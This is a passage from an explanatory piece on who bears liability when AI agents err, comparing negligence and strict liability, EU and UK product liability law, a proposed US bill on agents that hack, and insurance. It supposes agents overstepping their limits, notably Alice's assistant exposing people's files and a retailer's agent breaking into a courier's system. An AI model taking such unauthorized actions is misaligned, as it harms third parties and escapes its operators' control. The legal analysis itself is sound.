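The best argument for a negligence rule is that it makes liability depend on conduct a company can control. A developer has a defence if it tests its model, adds safeguards and discloses known weaknesses. In Alice's case, the company that supplied the browser tool might escape liability because the tool worked correctly. A negligence rule also avoids open-ended liability, which could discourage companies from offering useful agents.

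The best argument for strict liability is that victims shouldn't have to investigate a system they can't inspect. Strict liability would also cover harm that an agent caused even though every company had taken reasonable care. Under negligence, that loss stays with the victims, who may have gained nothing from the agent. Strict liability would move it to companies that profit from agents and can reduce the risk or spread its cost among their customers.

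Under strict liability, a developer whose agents cause one accident pays much less than one whose agents cause ten similar accidents. Some members' objection that it would treat careful and careless developers alike is therefore only partly true. A stronger objection is that a user like Alice might supervise her assistant less if someone else always paid for its mistakes.

The group also discussed compromises, such as restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, or capping the amount of liability. Another option was for one company to compensate the victim first, then recover the money from the others according to their share of responsibility. IMDA's paper doesn't recommend any of these.

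For the faulty headphones, UK law already works much like this last arrangement. The retailer owes the refund however careful it was, and can then try to recover its losses from its suppliers. A new strict liability rule would therefore add little for the headphones customer, but it could make a large difference to the people whose files Alice's assistant exposed.

### Newer laws and their limits

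The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't help a customer who is only owed a refund. It imposes liability without proof of negligence and covers injuries including medically recognised psychological harm. But its introductory text lists pure economic loss among the types of damage that don't create liability on their own.

An excessive refund falls outside the directive for the same reason. The directive could apply if a photo-storage company's agent had a defect that made it delete a customer's family pictures. But the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so a photographer who lost a client's wedding pictures couldn't rely on it. The UK's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, doesn't cover purely financial loss either.

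In the United States, two senators have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers hacking by agents, not their mistakes in general. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

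The bill targets conduct like that of Alice's assistant. An agent that misreads "stopped working" hasn't hacked anything, so the bill wouldn't help a US customer in the headphones buyer's position. The bill could affect a US retailer whose agent responded to a failed delivery lookup by breaking into the courier's system.

### Insurance

A retailer can't assume that its existing insurance covers an agent's mistakes. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they wouldn't usually pay for a wrong decision about a refund. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, also introduced optional exclusions that insurers can add to these policies for generative AI. Some insurers do cover AI failures. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from underperforming AI tools, including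 chatbots. Neither development shows how readily insurers pay such claims.

Even a suitable policy is unlikely to reimburse the late refunds, because the retailer owed that money anyway. Cover is more useful for payments it didn't owe. Suppose the agent wrongly pays £84 to each of 1,000 customers, and the policy covers this but requires the retailer to pay the first £10,000 of each claim (the excess). If the insurer treats every payment as a separate claim, the retailer recovers nothing. If it treats them as one claim because they have the same cause, the retailer recovers £74,000. The retailer should find out which rule applies before buying the policy, and it would need the audit trail to prove that the payments had a common cause.
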